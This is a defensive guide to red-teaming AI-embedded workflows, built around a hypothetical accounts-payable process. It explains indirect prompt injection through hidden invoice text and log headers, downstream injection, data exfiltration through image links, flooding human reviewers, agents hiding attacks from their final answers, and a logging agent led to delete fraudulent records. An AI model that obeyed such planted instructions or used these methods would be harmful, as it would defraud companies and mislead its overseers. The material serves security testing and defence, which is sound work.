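# Red-teaming AI-embedded workflows: prompt injection, injection through generated content, and overloaded human review

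## AI-embedded workflows and three ways to attack them

An AI-embedded workflow is a business process in which a language model does at least one step and the model's output feeds a later step. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use these models to sort mail, screen job applications, search security logs and prepare payments. Red-teaming such a workflow means attacking it with its owner's permission to find out how an outsider could use it to cause harm.

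Real attackers have begun to use prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on 7 October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their users. Two months earlier, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described criminals developing tools against AI agents, which are language models that can call other programs and act on the results.

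### An accounts-payable process

Take a hypothetical accounts-payable department, the part of a company that pays its suppliers. Its work runs in four steps:

1. Model A reads suppliers' emails and invoices and writes a summary into a ticket, a record in the department's task system.
2. Model B reads the ticket and the supplier database and drafts a payment or a change of bank details.
3. A clerk approves, changes or rejects the draft.
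4. The payment system executes whatever the clerk approved.

The models produce 300 drafts a day. Two clerks have five hours each to review them, an average of two minutes per draft. A ten-minute phone call to check a supplier's new account number takes up the time available for five drafts.

Accountants already worry about this arrangement. *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ* ("An invoice with altered bank details that only the AI sees"), a contributed article on the Russian accounting site Klerk.ru, describes a hypothetical polite supplier email with an extra line in white type on a white background. The accountant sees an ordinary invoice, while the agent also reads a request to replace the supplier's account number.

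An entry point is any place where text that an outsider can influence reaches a model. In the example, the supplier's email is an entry point. The ticket is another, because it gives model B text that model A derived from an outsider's message. The supplier database is also one if suppliers can fill in their own fields. A sink is any place where model output has an effect: a program, a display, a data store, another model or a person. The ticket is therefore a sink for model A as well as an entry point for model B. A review step is a point at which a person must approve, change or reject what a model proposes, such as the clerk's approval.

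### One sequence of tokens

When model A runs, the surrounding software joins the company's instructions and the supplier's email into a single text. The model splits that text into tokens and uses the same lookup table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers usually use role tags to mark one passage as the operator's instructions and another as the result of a tool. These tags are also tokens in the same sequence. They influence what the model does next, but no separate mechanism enforces them.

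Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a formal argument. Suppose an observer sees one vector from inside the model and must guess whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of vectors from the two sources differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best observer errs 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when TV is 1. The vectors that enter the model are certain to overlap, since the word "pay" has the same vector in the company's instructions as in an invoice. For the deeper layers, where each vector has taken on information from its surroundings, Pant and colleagues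 assume the overlap without proving it. Their conclusion concerns only perfect prevention and does not estimate how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to designs in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide evidence about those deeper layers in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to infer the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation that included text in the style of the model's own reasoning. The probe gave that text an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with everything in user-message tags. The wording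 therefore affected the probe's estimate more than the tags did. A probe shows what a model's activity encodes, which doesn't prove what drives its behaviour, but attacks in their agent tests did succeed more often where the probe found more confusion.

Attempts to fix the problem through training or prompting have a poor record. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models, all now old, and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Neither prompting nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings good engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

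Business mail makes the separation harder because it consists largely of requests. A supplier announcing a new account number wants the company to act on it, and model A is supposed to include that request in its summary without treating it as a change to its own task.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in, as when a customer persuades a support chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often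 the model's user.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and most early discussion assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions are in text the model retrieves. They showed, for example, that instructions hidden from a web page's visitors could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also foresaw injections that spread through workflows. An email assistant could read an injection and send it on, like a computer worm, or a model in one application could write it into memory that other applications share.

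Attackers can also inject instructions through data that doesn't look like a document, such as security logs. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a firm whose agents searched these logs for signs of attack. Attackers used a free-text header field in a web request to tell an agent to ignore a particular address for ten minutes, and it did. The story is second-hand and the firm is unnamed, but the attack is plausible because logs contain a lot of text chosen by outsiders.

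An injected instruction can also take effect long after it is planted. NetSPI's *Understanding Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-Integrated Workflows* includes a propagation stage between injection and execution. Staff forward the email, a shared folder synchronises, a database imports the file, and weeks may pass before a model reads the text. Testing only the inbox would miss most of those routes.

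### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers who first encounter prompt injection tend to think of SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes them into its own query, which the database then runs. NIST calls the flaw behind prompt injection similar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) classes both as failures that arise wherever one channel carries control and data with no structural boundary between them.

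The main objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a cure. Parameterised queries cure SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database interprets the command before the visitor's text fills the slot, so it always treats that text as a value. A language model has no such separation between commands and values to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. Detectors, special training and markers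 around untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He recommends some of them because they make attacks harder, but warns against any product whose seller claims to stop prompt injection.

David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a foundation for application security, describes agents in the same terms. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and treats the danger as one to reduce and manage. In his view, designers should assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do. He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges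 should drop to that party's. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model.

David C and NIST both advise designers to assume that injections will get through. They disagree only about whether to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, and on present evidence David C's caution is the safer basis for a design.

Under his rule, model A in the accounts payable workflow should have only a stranger's permissions, because it reads mail from strangers. It may submit a request but may not alter a supplier's record. The same limit applies to model B, which reads what model A wrote. This is awkward because it leaves the authority to move money with the clerk, who has two minutes for the review.

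### Three attack classes

An indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model carries them out as part of its task. In the example, the attack happens at step 1. An invoice contains text that no human reader would notice, and model A writes in the ticket that the supplier has changed banks, although this appears nowhere in the visible invoice.

In a downstream injection, a model's output carries harmful content to a later model or program. For example, model A might copy a passage from the invoice into the ticket, and model B might then follow it as an instruction. Or the passage might contain web code that the ticket system runs when a clerk opens the page. Either attack can work even if model A only quotes the invoice accurately. NIST lists using model output without supervision to fill a web page or build a command as a separate risk. In OWASP's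 2026 ranking of risks in language-model applications, prompt injection stays in first place and improper output handling has its own entry, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Review saturation is a state in which reviewers get more items than they can examine properly. An attacker can cause it at step 3 to get a harmful item approved among the harmless ones. Two hundred extra invoices, each small and plausible, raise the day's drafts to 500 and cut the review time for each from 120 seconds to 72. None of the extra invoices needs to contain an injection. Saturation can also occur without an attacker, for example at the end of a quarter. Nothing visibly breaks, because the clerks keep approving drafts and the payment system keeps paying them.

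An attacker can combine all three. An instruction in an invoice leads model A to write a false but tidy explanation into the ticket, model B uses it to draft the change of bank details, and the draft arrives on the day of the flood. A clerk who checks the draft against the ticket is then comparing one model's output with another's. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested this kind of concealment in a public competition. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it succeeded and the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks. A record of the agent's actions would in principle expose the deception, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

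### How red-teaming differs from a benchmark, a penetration test and an audit

A red-team campaign is one round of testing with a written scope, goals and an end date. The testers start from a harm, such as a payment to the wrong account, and look for any path through the workflow that leads to it. Each path they can document with evidence is a finding.

A benchmark run tests a model or agent on a fixed set of cases and produces a score, often the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Fixed cases allow comparison between models, but they also become outdated. Dziemian and colleagues observe that static benchmarks keep using old attacks while attacks and defences change. Red-teamers use adaptive attacks, which they revise based on how the defence responded, and software can do part of this work. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt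 injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an agent holds a user's private details and summarises an email that the attacker controls. Automated attackers repeatedly rewrite the email, guided by the agent's responses, until the agent sends the details out. Google makes the attacks as strong as it can, reasoning that the failure of a weak attack reveals little. Even so, NIST warns that an evaluation describes one moment and may underestimate what someone with more time, money or luck could find.

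A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into computer systems through flaws in software, configuration or access controls. The attack on the accounts-payable process can succeed without a break-in, using only actions that the access rules permit. The supplier sends an email, model A writes a ticket, model B drafts a change and the clerk approves it. A penetration tester whose brief covers only the network and the login page could correctly report that both are secure and still miss this attack.

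An audit uses documents, settings and records to check whether a process meets written requirements. If a clerk must approve every change of bank details, the auditor checks that each change has an approval, and will find one for every change even on the day the clerk was flooded with requests.

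## Writing a threat model for one workflow and setting the scope

A threat model is a written account of the ways someone could make a system cause harm. OWASP organises the work around four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. Testers need answers to the first two before they start testing, and many companies don't have them. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that every security team they talk to describes having agents in production and no threat model that covers them.

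A threat model should cover one workflow. "Our use of AI" is too broad to design a test around, and a threat model of model A alone would leave out the clerk and the payment system.

### Following one invoice

The team starts by picking one ordinary invoice and drawing a diagram of everywhere its text goes, from the supplier's email to the payment. The clerks should help, because they know about routes that appear in no technical diagram, such as pasting a supplier's explanation into a ticket by hand. Beside each arrow, the team notes whether it carries free text or a value in a fixed format, because a field that accepts only account numbers can hold a wrong number but cannot hold an instruction.

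From the drawing, the team makes five lists. For the accounts-payable process they might look like this:

- Entry points: email bodies, invoice attachments (including text too small or pale to see), the ticket, and any supplier-database fields that suppliers fill in themselves.
- Model calls: model A's summary and model B's draft.
- Stores: the mailbox, the ticket system, the supplier database and the logs.
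- Sinks: the ticket page in the clerk's browser, model B, the approval screen, the supplier record and the payment system.
- Review steps: the clerk's approval.

AI agents fit badly into data-flow diagrams, which predate language models. STRIDE, a method Microsoft developed in the 1990s, sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing and tampering. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, points out that an AI agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. One process may trust an agent that another should treat as a hostile outsider. It helps to draw a separate box for each model call instead of one box labelled "AI agent". The ticket system can then accept model A as an internal service, while model B treats model A's output as untrusted text.

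### Writers and permissions

The team writes down who can put text into each entry point. Anyone with an email address can write to the mailbox and, through model A, influence the ticket. Registered suppliers can fill in their database fields, and so can anyone who has stolen a supplier's login.

The team can work this out mechanically by marking the mailbox as open to outsiders and copying the mark along each arrow to everything downstream. It removes the mark only where a person or program has checked the value against a source outsiders can't influence. In the accounts-payable drawing, the mark reaches the clerk's screen.

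Next, the team records which account performs each action and what else that account could do. Software usually runs under its own accounts, which OWASP calls non-human identities. OWASP warns that these accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. Security teams therefore have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

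Suppose model B's account can edit supplier records because the developer found that easier than creating a second account for drafts. The software normally sends every change to the clerk, but the database doesn't enforce this. If one of model B's tools can reach the database directly, an injected instruction could change an account number without any clerk seeing it. A diagram of the intended process would not show this access, so permissions need a separate list.

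### Goals that a tester can check

The team should state each of the attacker's goals as an outcome that somebody can check after the test. "Steal money" is too vague. Two suitable goals are "The supplier record contains account number X, which the supplier never requested" and "A marked record from the supplier database arrives at a server outside the company."

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) offers a simple way to write such goals down. It separates the user's harmless task, u, from the attacker's objective, z, and the injected content, x. In the paper's example, u is to pay a bill, z is to transfer as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and x is the text in the bill meant to cause that transfer. The agent's sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. The attack succeeds if the trajectory completes z, regardless of how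 x is worded or which route the agent took. A tester would want a more specific z, such as any payment at all to a named account, because two people could disagree about whether a transfer of five euros meets the paper's version.

Zhu and Yang also write out the tool calls that would lead to z and measure how far along that path each attempt gets. Their attack generator uses this measure to improve its next attempts. In a simulated workflow based on Slack, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best automatic method they tested it against. They compared whole methods, so the result doesn't show how much the progress measure contributed.

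Recording how far an attack got is useful to defenders too. For a fraudulent change of bank details, the milestones would be a false account number in the ticket, the same number in the draft, the clerk's approval and the changed record. If an attempt reached the clerk and the clerk rejected it, both models had already failed. A record of only final outcomes would not distinguish that attempt from one that model A ignored.

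Zhu and Yang assume the attacker can place content only once and can't react. That doesn't suit accounts payable, where a supplier can read the company's reply and write again. The team should therefore state how many messages the attacker may send and which replies the attacker can see.

### OWASP's six questions

A team that lists only the attacks it can think of will miss some. OWASP's decision path has six questions, and each yes answer adds threats to the list, up to 17.

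| Question | Threats that a yes adds |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; actions that nobody can trace |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Poisoned memory; false output that later steps repeat and reinforce |
| Does it act through tools, commands or other systems? | Misused tools; privileges that are too broad or wrongly inherited; exhausted resources; harmful generated code; abuse of protocols between agents; compromised components |
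| Does the system use authentication to verify users, tools or services? | Impersonation of a user or an agent |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulated users |
| Do several agents interact? | Poisoned messages between agents; abuse of delegation between agents; rogue agents |

For accounts payable, the answer to the last four questions is clearly yes. The first is less clear because ordinary software fixes the order of the steps. It is safer to answer yes wherever a model reads outside text, since injected text can still change what model A writes within its fixed step. A team that answers no would skip manipulated goals, the category where OWASP puts the agent version of prompt injection.

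The question about memory should also be interpreted broadly. Neither model retains earlier invoices, but old tickets and supplier records act as memory if a later run reads them. OWASP describes an attacker who keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent transactions to an expenses agent. The agent flags them at first, then adapts and begins to approve them as normal.

That case comes from a worked example in OWASP's guide, in which an agent processes employees' expense claims. It is the guide's closest match to accounts payable. The example covers nine threats, including an attacker who overwhelms the human reviewers with requests, but it leaves out the manipulation of users. OWASP puts that threat in its example of an office assistant, where an injection makes the assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the answer and wires the money, without the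 assistant ever touching a payment system. A team that copied the expenses example would miss this fraud, which is the most relevant one to a department that pays suppliers. Asking the question about people would bring it up.

Some of the 17 threats overlap. For instance, OWASP mentions hijacked agents under both manipulated goals and misused tools. The team can use either label as long as somebody tests the path. OWASP also leaves general application flaws to its other guides, so the team may need its own drawing to find a path in which a ticket page runs an outsider's web code.

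### Two quick screens

A full threat model takes days, and a company may have dozens of workflows. Two short checks can help it decide which to examine first, but they don't provide enough information to assign a risk tier.

The older check comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to send the private data out. Willison lists such attacks on more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to GitLab's Duo chatbot in 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

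Outside communication is easy to overlook because an agent can do it without an email tool. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link is enough, since the address can contain the stolen data. In accounts payable, a ticket page that loads images from the web would complete the trifecta if a model with access to supplier records wrote its text.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker can change a supplier's account number without any confidential data leaving the company. Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

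Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context, the text it is working from. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research produces a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

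Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could tell it to forward private messages to the attacker. The developer can block the attack by letting the bot read only mail from trusted senders, by removing its access to real private data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The examples are hypothetical, and Meta reports no measurements of how well the rule works.

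Applying the rule to accounts payable one session at a time can miss a path that has all three properties. Model A reads strangers' mail and writes tickets, so it has A and C. Model B reads the supplier database and drafts changes, so it has B and C. Each seems to pass, but model B also reads the ticket, which contains text that an outsider influenced, so the complete path has A, B and C. Starting model B in a fresh session doesn't help if the ticket contains the attacker's text. Meta describes the aim as preventing an attack from completing the chain from A through B to C, which is a good reason to apply the rule to whole paths.

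After the correction, the clerk's approval counts as the supervision the rule requires, so accounts payable passes again. The rule's most serious weakness for testing is that any approval satisfies it, whereas a tester wants to know whether a clerk with two minutes per draft would reject a bad one. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning and that human approval is sometimes disruptive or ineffective. Meta also says the rule can't prevent agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges, or misinformation in an agent's answers.

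Willison later updated his post with his own objection to Meta's diagram, which marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as safe. He argues that this combination can cause harm even without access to private data. Flooding the clerks with invoices is one example.

Failing either screen is therefore a good reason to start a full threat model immediately. A workflow that passes both should still be tested, because passing gives little evidence about fraud or overloaded reviewers.

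### Paths through accounts payable

The team then combines the lists and goals into paths. Each path starts at an entry point, ends at a sink and leads to a harm. The team turns each path into a test with a checkable outcome.

| Entry point | Sink | Harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-invisible text in an invoice | Supplier record, by way of the ticket, model B and the clerk | Later payments go to the attacker | Send a test invoice with a hidden request to change the account. Look for the test account number in the ticket, the draft and the record. |
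| Email body that openly asks for a change of bank details under a false name | Supplier record | Later payments go to the attacker | Send the request from an address not on file. Check whether anyone contacts the supplier before approving it. |
| Notes field that suppliers fill in | Draft payment | The company pays the wrong amount | Put a harmless instruction in a test supplier's notes. Compare the draft with one made while the field was empty. |
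| Invoice text that model A quotes in the ticket | Ticket page in the clerk's browser | The attacker acts with the clerk's login | Include harmless marker code in the invoice. Check whether it runs when a clerk opens the page. |
| Ticket text that steers model B's explanation | Approval screen that loads outside images | Another supplier's data leaves the company | Plant a fake supplier record with a unique string. Check whether the string reaches the testers' server. |
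| Ticket text that tells model B to edit a record | Supplier database | An account changes without approval | Log in as model B's account, without the model, and try to edit a test supplier's record. |
| Email that requests a change of account while a payment is waiting | Payment system | An approved payment goes to a different account | Approve a test payment, change the account before it runs, and see which account receives the money. |
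| Many small, plausible invoices | The clerk's approval | A harmful draft gets through among harmless ones | Add 200 test invoices and one planted test item. Record what the clerks do with it. |

For each test involving a model, the testers should also run a control, such as the same invoice without the hidden text. Model A may misread a blurred account number on its own, and without the control the team might mistake that error for a successful attack.

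### What a test of the model alone misses

Three of these tests need no injected instruction. The false email is an ordinary request, and the tests of model B's account and of the waiting payment would give the same results whichever model the company used. A team that only fed the two models hostile text and read their answers would find none of these flaws.

Permissions determine what a successful injection can do. If model B follows an injected instruction but its account can only save drafts, the attack produces only a bad draft. If the account can edit records, the attacker can change where the money goes. OWASP describes agents that inherit more permissions than they need from a user's session or a service account, as well as interfaces that grant broader access than the task requires.

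Integration can create failures even when each connection enforces its limits correctly. OWASP gives the example of an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one tool, as its rules allow, and then includes it in a response that others can see. In accounts payable, model B is allowed to read every supplier's record and to write an explanation for the clerk. If that explanation includes an image whose address contains one of those records, the record leaks when the approval screen loads the image.

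A test of the model alone can also make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Zhu and Yang found that a weaker agent may have a low attack success rate only because it can't complete tasks, including the attacker's. If the company later installs a more capable model, the rate may rise even with the same permissions. Zhu and Yang recommend judging an agent's usefulness and risk together, and the control runs measure its usefulness.

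### Checking the list with MAESTRO and the Cloud Security Alliance guide

The paths above start from harms, while Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, starts from components. His method, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. A team using it sorts the system's components into these layers, goes through a catalogue of threats for each layer, and looks for attacks that cross between layers. The team then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and keeps monitoring. In one of Huang's cross-layer examples, an attacker gets in through the infrastructure and poisons the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model.

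Huang designed MAESTRO because he found older methods such as STRIDE too narrow for agents that learn, act unpredictably and interact with each other. Bishop Fox recommends using both MAESTRO and STRIDE. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but chose not to follow it. OWASP thought a methodology could put off newcomers, and it wanted to concentrate on agents, whereas MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine-learning threats.

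For accounts payable, much of the catalogue is someone else's responsibility. A company that rents its models can do little about an attacker who tampers with the training data. The monitoring layer is more useful because it includes two threats that none of the eight paths covers: logs that leak confidential data, and attackers who hide their traces by feeding the monitoring system false information. MAESTRO therefore works best as a second pass, after the team has listed its own paths, to find components it missed.

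The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review on 22 June. *MAESTRO v2* expands the framework from seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. It adds layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity that cut across the rest. A team that adopts MAESTRO now should record which version it used.

Huang (2025) also led the alliance's guide to red-teaming agents, which sorts tests into twelve categories:

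1. authorisation and control hijacking
2. checker-out-of-the-loop
3. interaction with critical systems
4. manipulation of goals and instructions
5. exploitation of hallucinations, meaning a model's false but plausible output
6. chains of impact and the extent of the damage
7. poisoning of knowledge bases
8. manipulation of memory and context
9. exploitation of several agents and their coordination
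10. exhaustion of resources and services
11. attacks on the supply chain and dependencies
12. untraceability

The guide is for experienced testers and concentrates on how to find weaknesses. It does not cover threat modelling, risk ranking, mitigation or the weaknesses of a model in isolation. Huang wants testers to examine how those weaknesses show up in an agent operating in its environment. The guide describes twelve kinds of test, and a team would need its own threat model to tell which ones matter to its clerks.

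The team can find gaps by checking its finished threat model against the categories. The eight accounts-payable paths include no attack on the supply chain, although the program that extracts text from invoices is probably someone else's software. They also leave out untraceability. The team could add a test for each, or write down why it chose not to.

### The scope document

Testers also need written permission, with limits clear enough that nobody has to interpret them during a test. The workflow's owner, the head of accounts payable, and the security team should sign the scope document before testing starts.

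The scope should name the systems that are included and excluded. For accounts payable, the testers might use a separate mailbox, both models, the ticket system, a copy of the supplier database, the approval screen and a payment system with no connection to the bank. The live database and other departments' mailboxes would be excluded. The copies must have the same permissions as the live systems, because the permission tests are worthless if an administrator gives the test accounts extra rights for convenience. The team should also record the versions of the models, their instructions and their settings, because the results apply only to that combination.

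The test data should consist of invented suppliers with email addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts that the testers control. A careful clerk may ring a supplier to confirm a change, and the call should reach a tester, not a stranger. Each record needs a unique string that the testers can recognise if it turns up elsewhere. A private register of everything they plant lets them remove it later without using visible labels, which would alert the clerks.

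The scope should list allowed effects separately. The testers may create tickets and drafts, change the records of invented suppliers, and run harmless marker code in a clerk's browser. They may not pay anyone, open real suppliers' records, or send mail to non-test addresses. The flood of test invoices needs a numerical limit, such as 200 on an agreed day, because even fake invoices take up clerks' time and may delay payments to real suppliers.

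Other companies probably host the mail, the models and the ticket system. The team should check their terms on security testing, get permission where necessary and write down a contact at each. A provider that mistakes the test for a real attack might suspend the account, which could stop the live process. The testers shouldn't impersonate a real supplier without its agreement. The clerks' manager and any employee representatives should know that the test will record how people work.

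Stop conditions are events that require testing to halt, even if the testers are close to a result. Examples are a change to a real supplier's record, a test item in a live payment run, planted text in a system outside the scope, and a delay of more than one working day for real invoices. Several named people should have the authority to stop the test, and at least one must be reachable whenever it runs. Planted instructions can still take effect after the testers stop, so the stop procedure must include suspending the test accounts and removing every item listed in the register.

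The testers need the logs to show which step failed, so the logs for every run should contain the full text that each model received and produced, every tool call with the account that made it, the clerk's decision, and the time of each. Neither model should have permission to alter the logs. In OWASP's expenses example, the attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent delete the fraudulent transactions. Because the logs will also contain working attacks and possibly confidential data, the scope document should state who may read them and when the team will delete them.

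The campaign needs end criteria as well as an end date. Testing is complete when the testers have made the planned number of attempts on every path, saved the evidence for each goal they reached, and removed everything they planted. Reaching one goal early doesn't end the campaign, because a successful hidden instruction in an invoice doesn't show whether model B's account can edit the database. If the end date comes first, the testers list the paths they didn't finish as untested.

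## Setting the risk tier and the testing schedule

A risk tier is a group of workflows that have similar possible harm and exposure and share a testing schedule. Companies need tiers because testers' time is limited. The eight accounts-payable paths take a small team days to test, and a company with forty workflows can't give each one that much time.

### Five properties

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's national cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) gives a longer list in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That list includes authority over transactions, access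 to sensitive data, autonomy and connections to other systems. For a workflow that reads outside text, five properties cover most of what matters. The scores below are illustrative.

| Property | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders write to its inputs? | No | Only known parties, such as registered suppliers | Anyone |
| What data can it reach? | Public information | Ordinary business records | Sensitive personal data, passwords or trade secrets |
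| Can the company undo its actions? | Yes, quickly, or it takes none | Yes, at some cost | Not reliably |
| How much runs without review? | Nothing | Some actions | Most or all actions |
| How many people does one error touch? | One employee | A team or a few outside parties | Many customers or the public |

The team should score what the permissions allow, which may be more than the designers intended. It should also consider time when scoring reversibility. AIUC suggests tracking how long a company needs to detect, contain and reverse a wrong action. If a bank can recall a transfer only on the day of payment and the company usually notices fraud after a week, the transfer is irreversible in practice.

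### A points total or a single decisive property

Suppose 7 to 10 points put a workflow in the top tier, 4 to 6 in the middle and 0 to 3 at the bottom. Accounts payable gets 2 points because anyone can email an invoice, 1 for supplier records, 2 because a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover, 0 because a clerk approves every draft, and 1 because an error affects the company and a supplier. The total is 6, so accounts payable falls in the middle tier even though it can send money to criminals.

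The total is low because addition lets a good score on one property offset a bad score on another. When nobody can reliably undo a workflow's actions, 50 of the 81 possible combinations of scores on the other four properties still give a total of 6 or less. The zero for review is also doubtful, since the clerks have two minutes per draft and nobody has measured how many bad drafts they catch. If the team counts an unmeasured review as no review, accounts payable gets 8 points and moves to the top tier, so its tier depends on one disputed judgement.

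The alternative is a rule that puts a workflow in the top tier if it has one particular property, whatever its other scores. A workflow's owner will find such a rule harder to dispute, but the property is hard to choose. "Outsiders can write to the inputs" would put a tool that summarises public newsletters for one reader in the top tier. "The company can't undo the action", read literally, covers every workflow that sends an email. A usable rule needs a threshold, such as "one error can cause a loss of more than €10,000 that the company can't reliably reverse". AIUC argues against universal numerical thresholds for financial institutions, but a company can set its own.

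It makes sense to use both methods. Workflows that could cause serious, irreversible harm should go in the top tier, and points should determine the tier for the rest. Any workflow with all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta should go in at least the middle tier, because a points total doesn't account for dangerous combinations.

Someone other than the workflow's owner should check the risk tier. AIUC recommends that a function separate from development and operation challenge the risk classification. The head of accounts payable wants invoices paid on time, and so has a reason to prefer the tier with fewer tests.

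### Testing by the calendar and testing after a change

Calendar testing happens on fixed dates, whether or not anything has changed, while change-triggered testing happens when someone alters the workflow or publishes a new attack. If a company tests once a year and makes changes at random times, a change goes untested for six months on average, and for up to a year.

Triggered tests shorten that wait, but only for changes that somebody notices. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only when first deploying it. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Reliance on the agent grew gradually, so it might never have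 triggered a test, but a test on a fixed date would at least have made somebody check the agent again.

For accounts payable, the triggers might be these:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of model A or model B | The paths that use hidden invoice text, the supplier's notes field, quoted code and the image that leaks data |
| New prompt | Those same paths, where they pass through the model with the new prompt |
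| New tool | Every path that can now reach the tool, after the team updates its drawing |
| New data source | Who can write to the source, and what happens to a harmless instruction in it |
| New permission | What the account can do when a tester uses it without the model |
| Fewer clerks, a new approval screen or a higher approval limit | The false email and the flood of invoices |
| Newly published attack | A harmless version at each entry point where it could work |

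AIUC's own list of triggers also includes changes to memory, hosting, scale and the monitoring system, as well as incidents and near misses. AIUC accepts a targeted retest instead of a full one if the company can show which parts the change doesn't affect. This is fairly easy for a new database permission but much harder for a new model, because the new model processes everything the old one did.

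AIUC uses the term "operating envelope" for the tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which a company has approved a system. The envelope can change without any technical work. If the head of accounts payable raises the limit for single-clerk approval from €10,000 to €50,000, the earlier tests will have covered a less dangerous process, even if the software is identical. AIUC recommends revisiting the decision to deploy before the expanded use begins.

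### Why a new model can undo an old result

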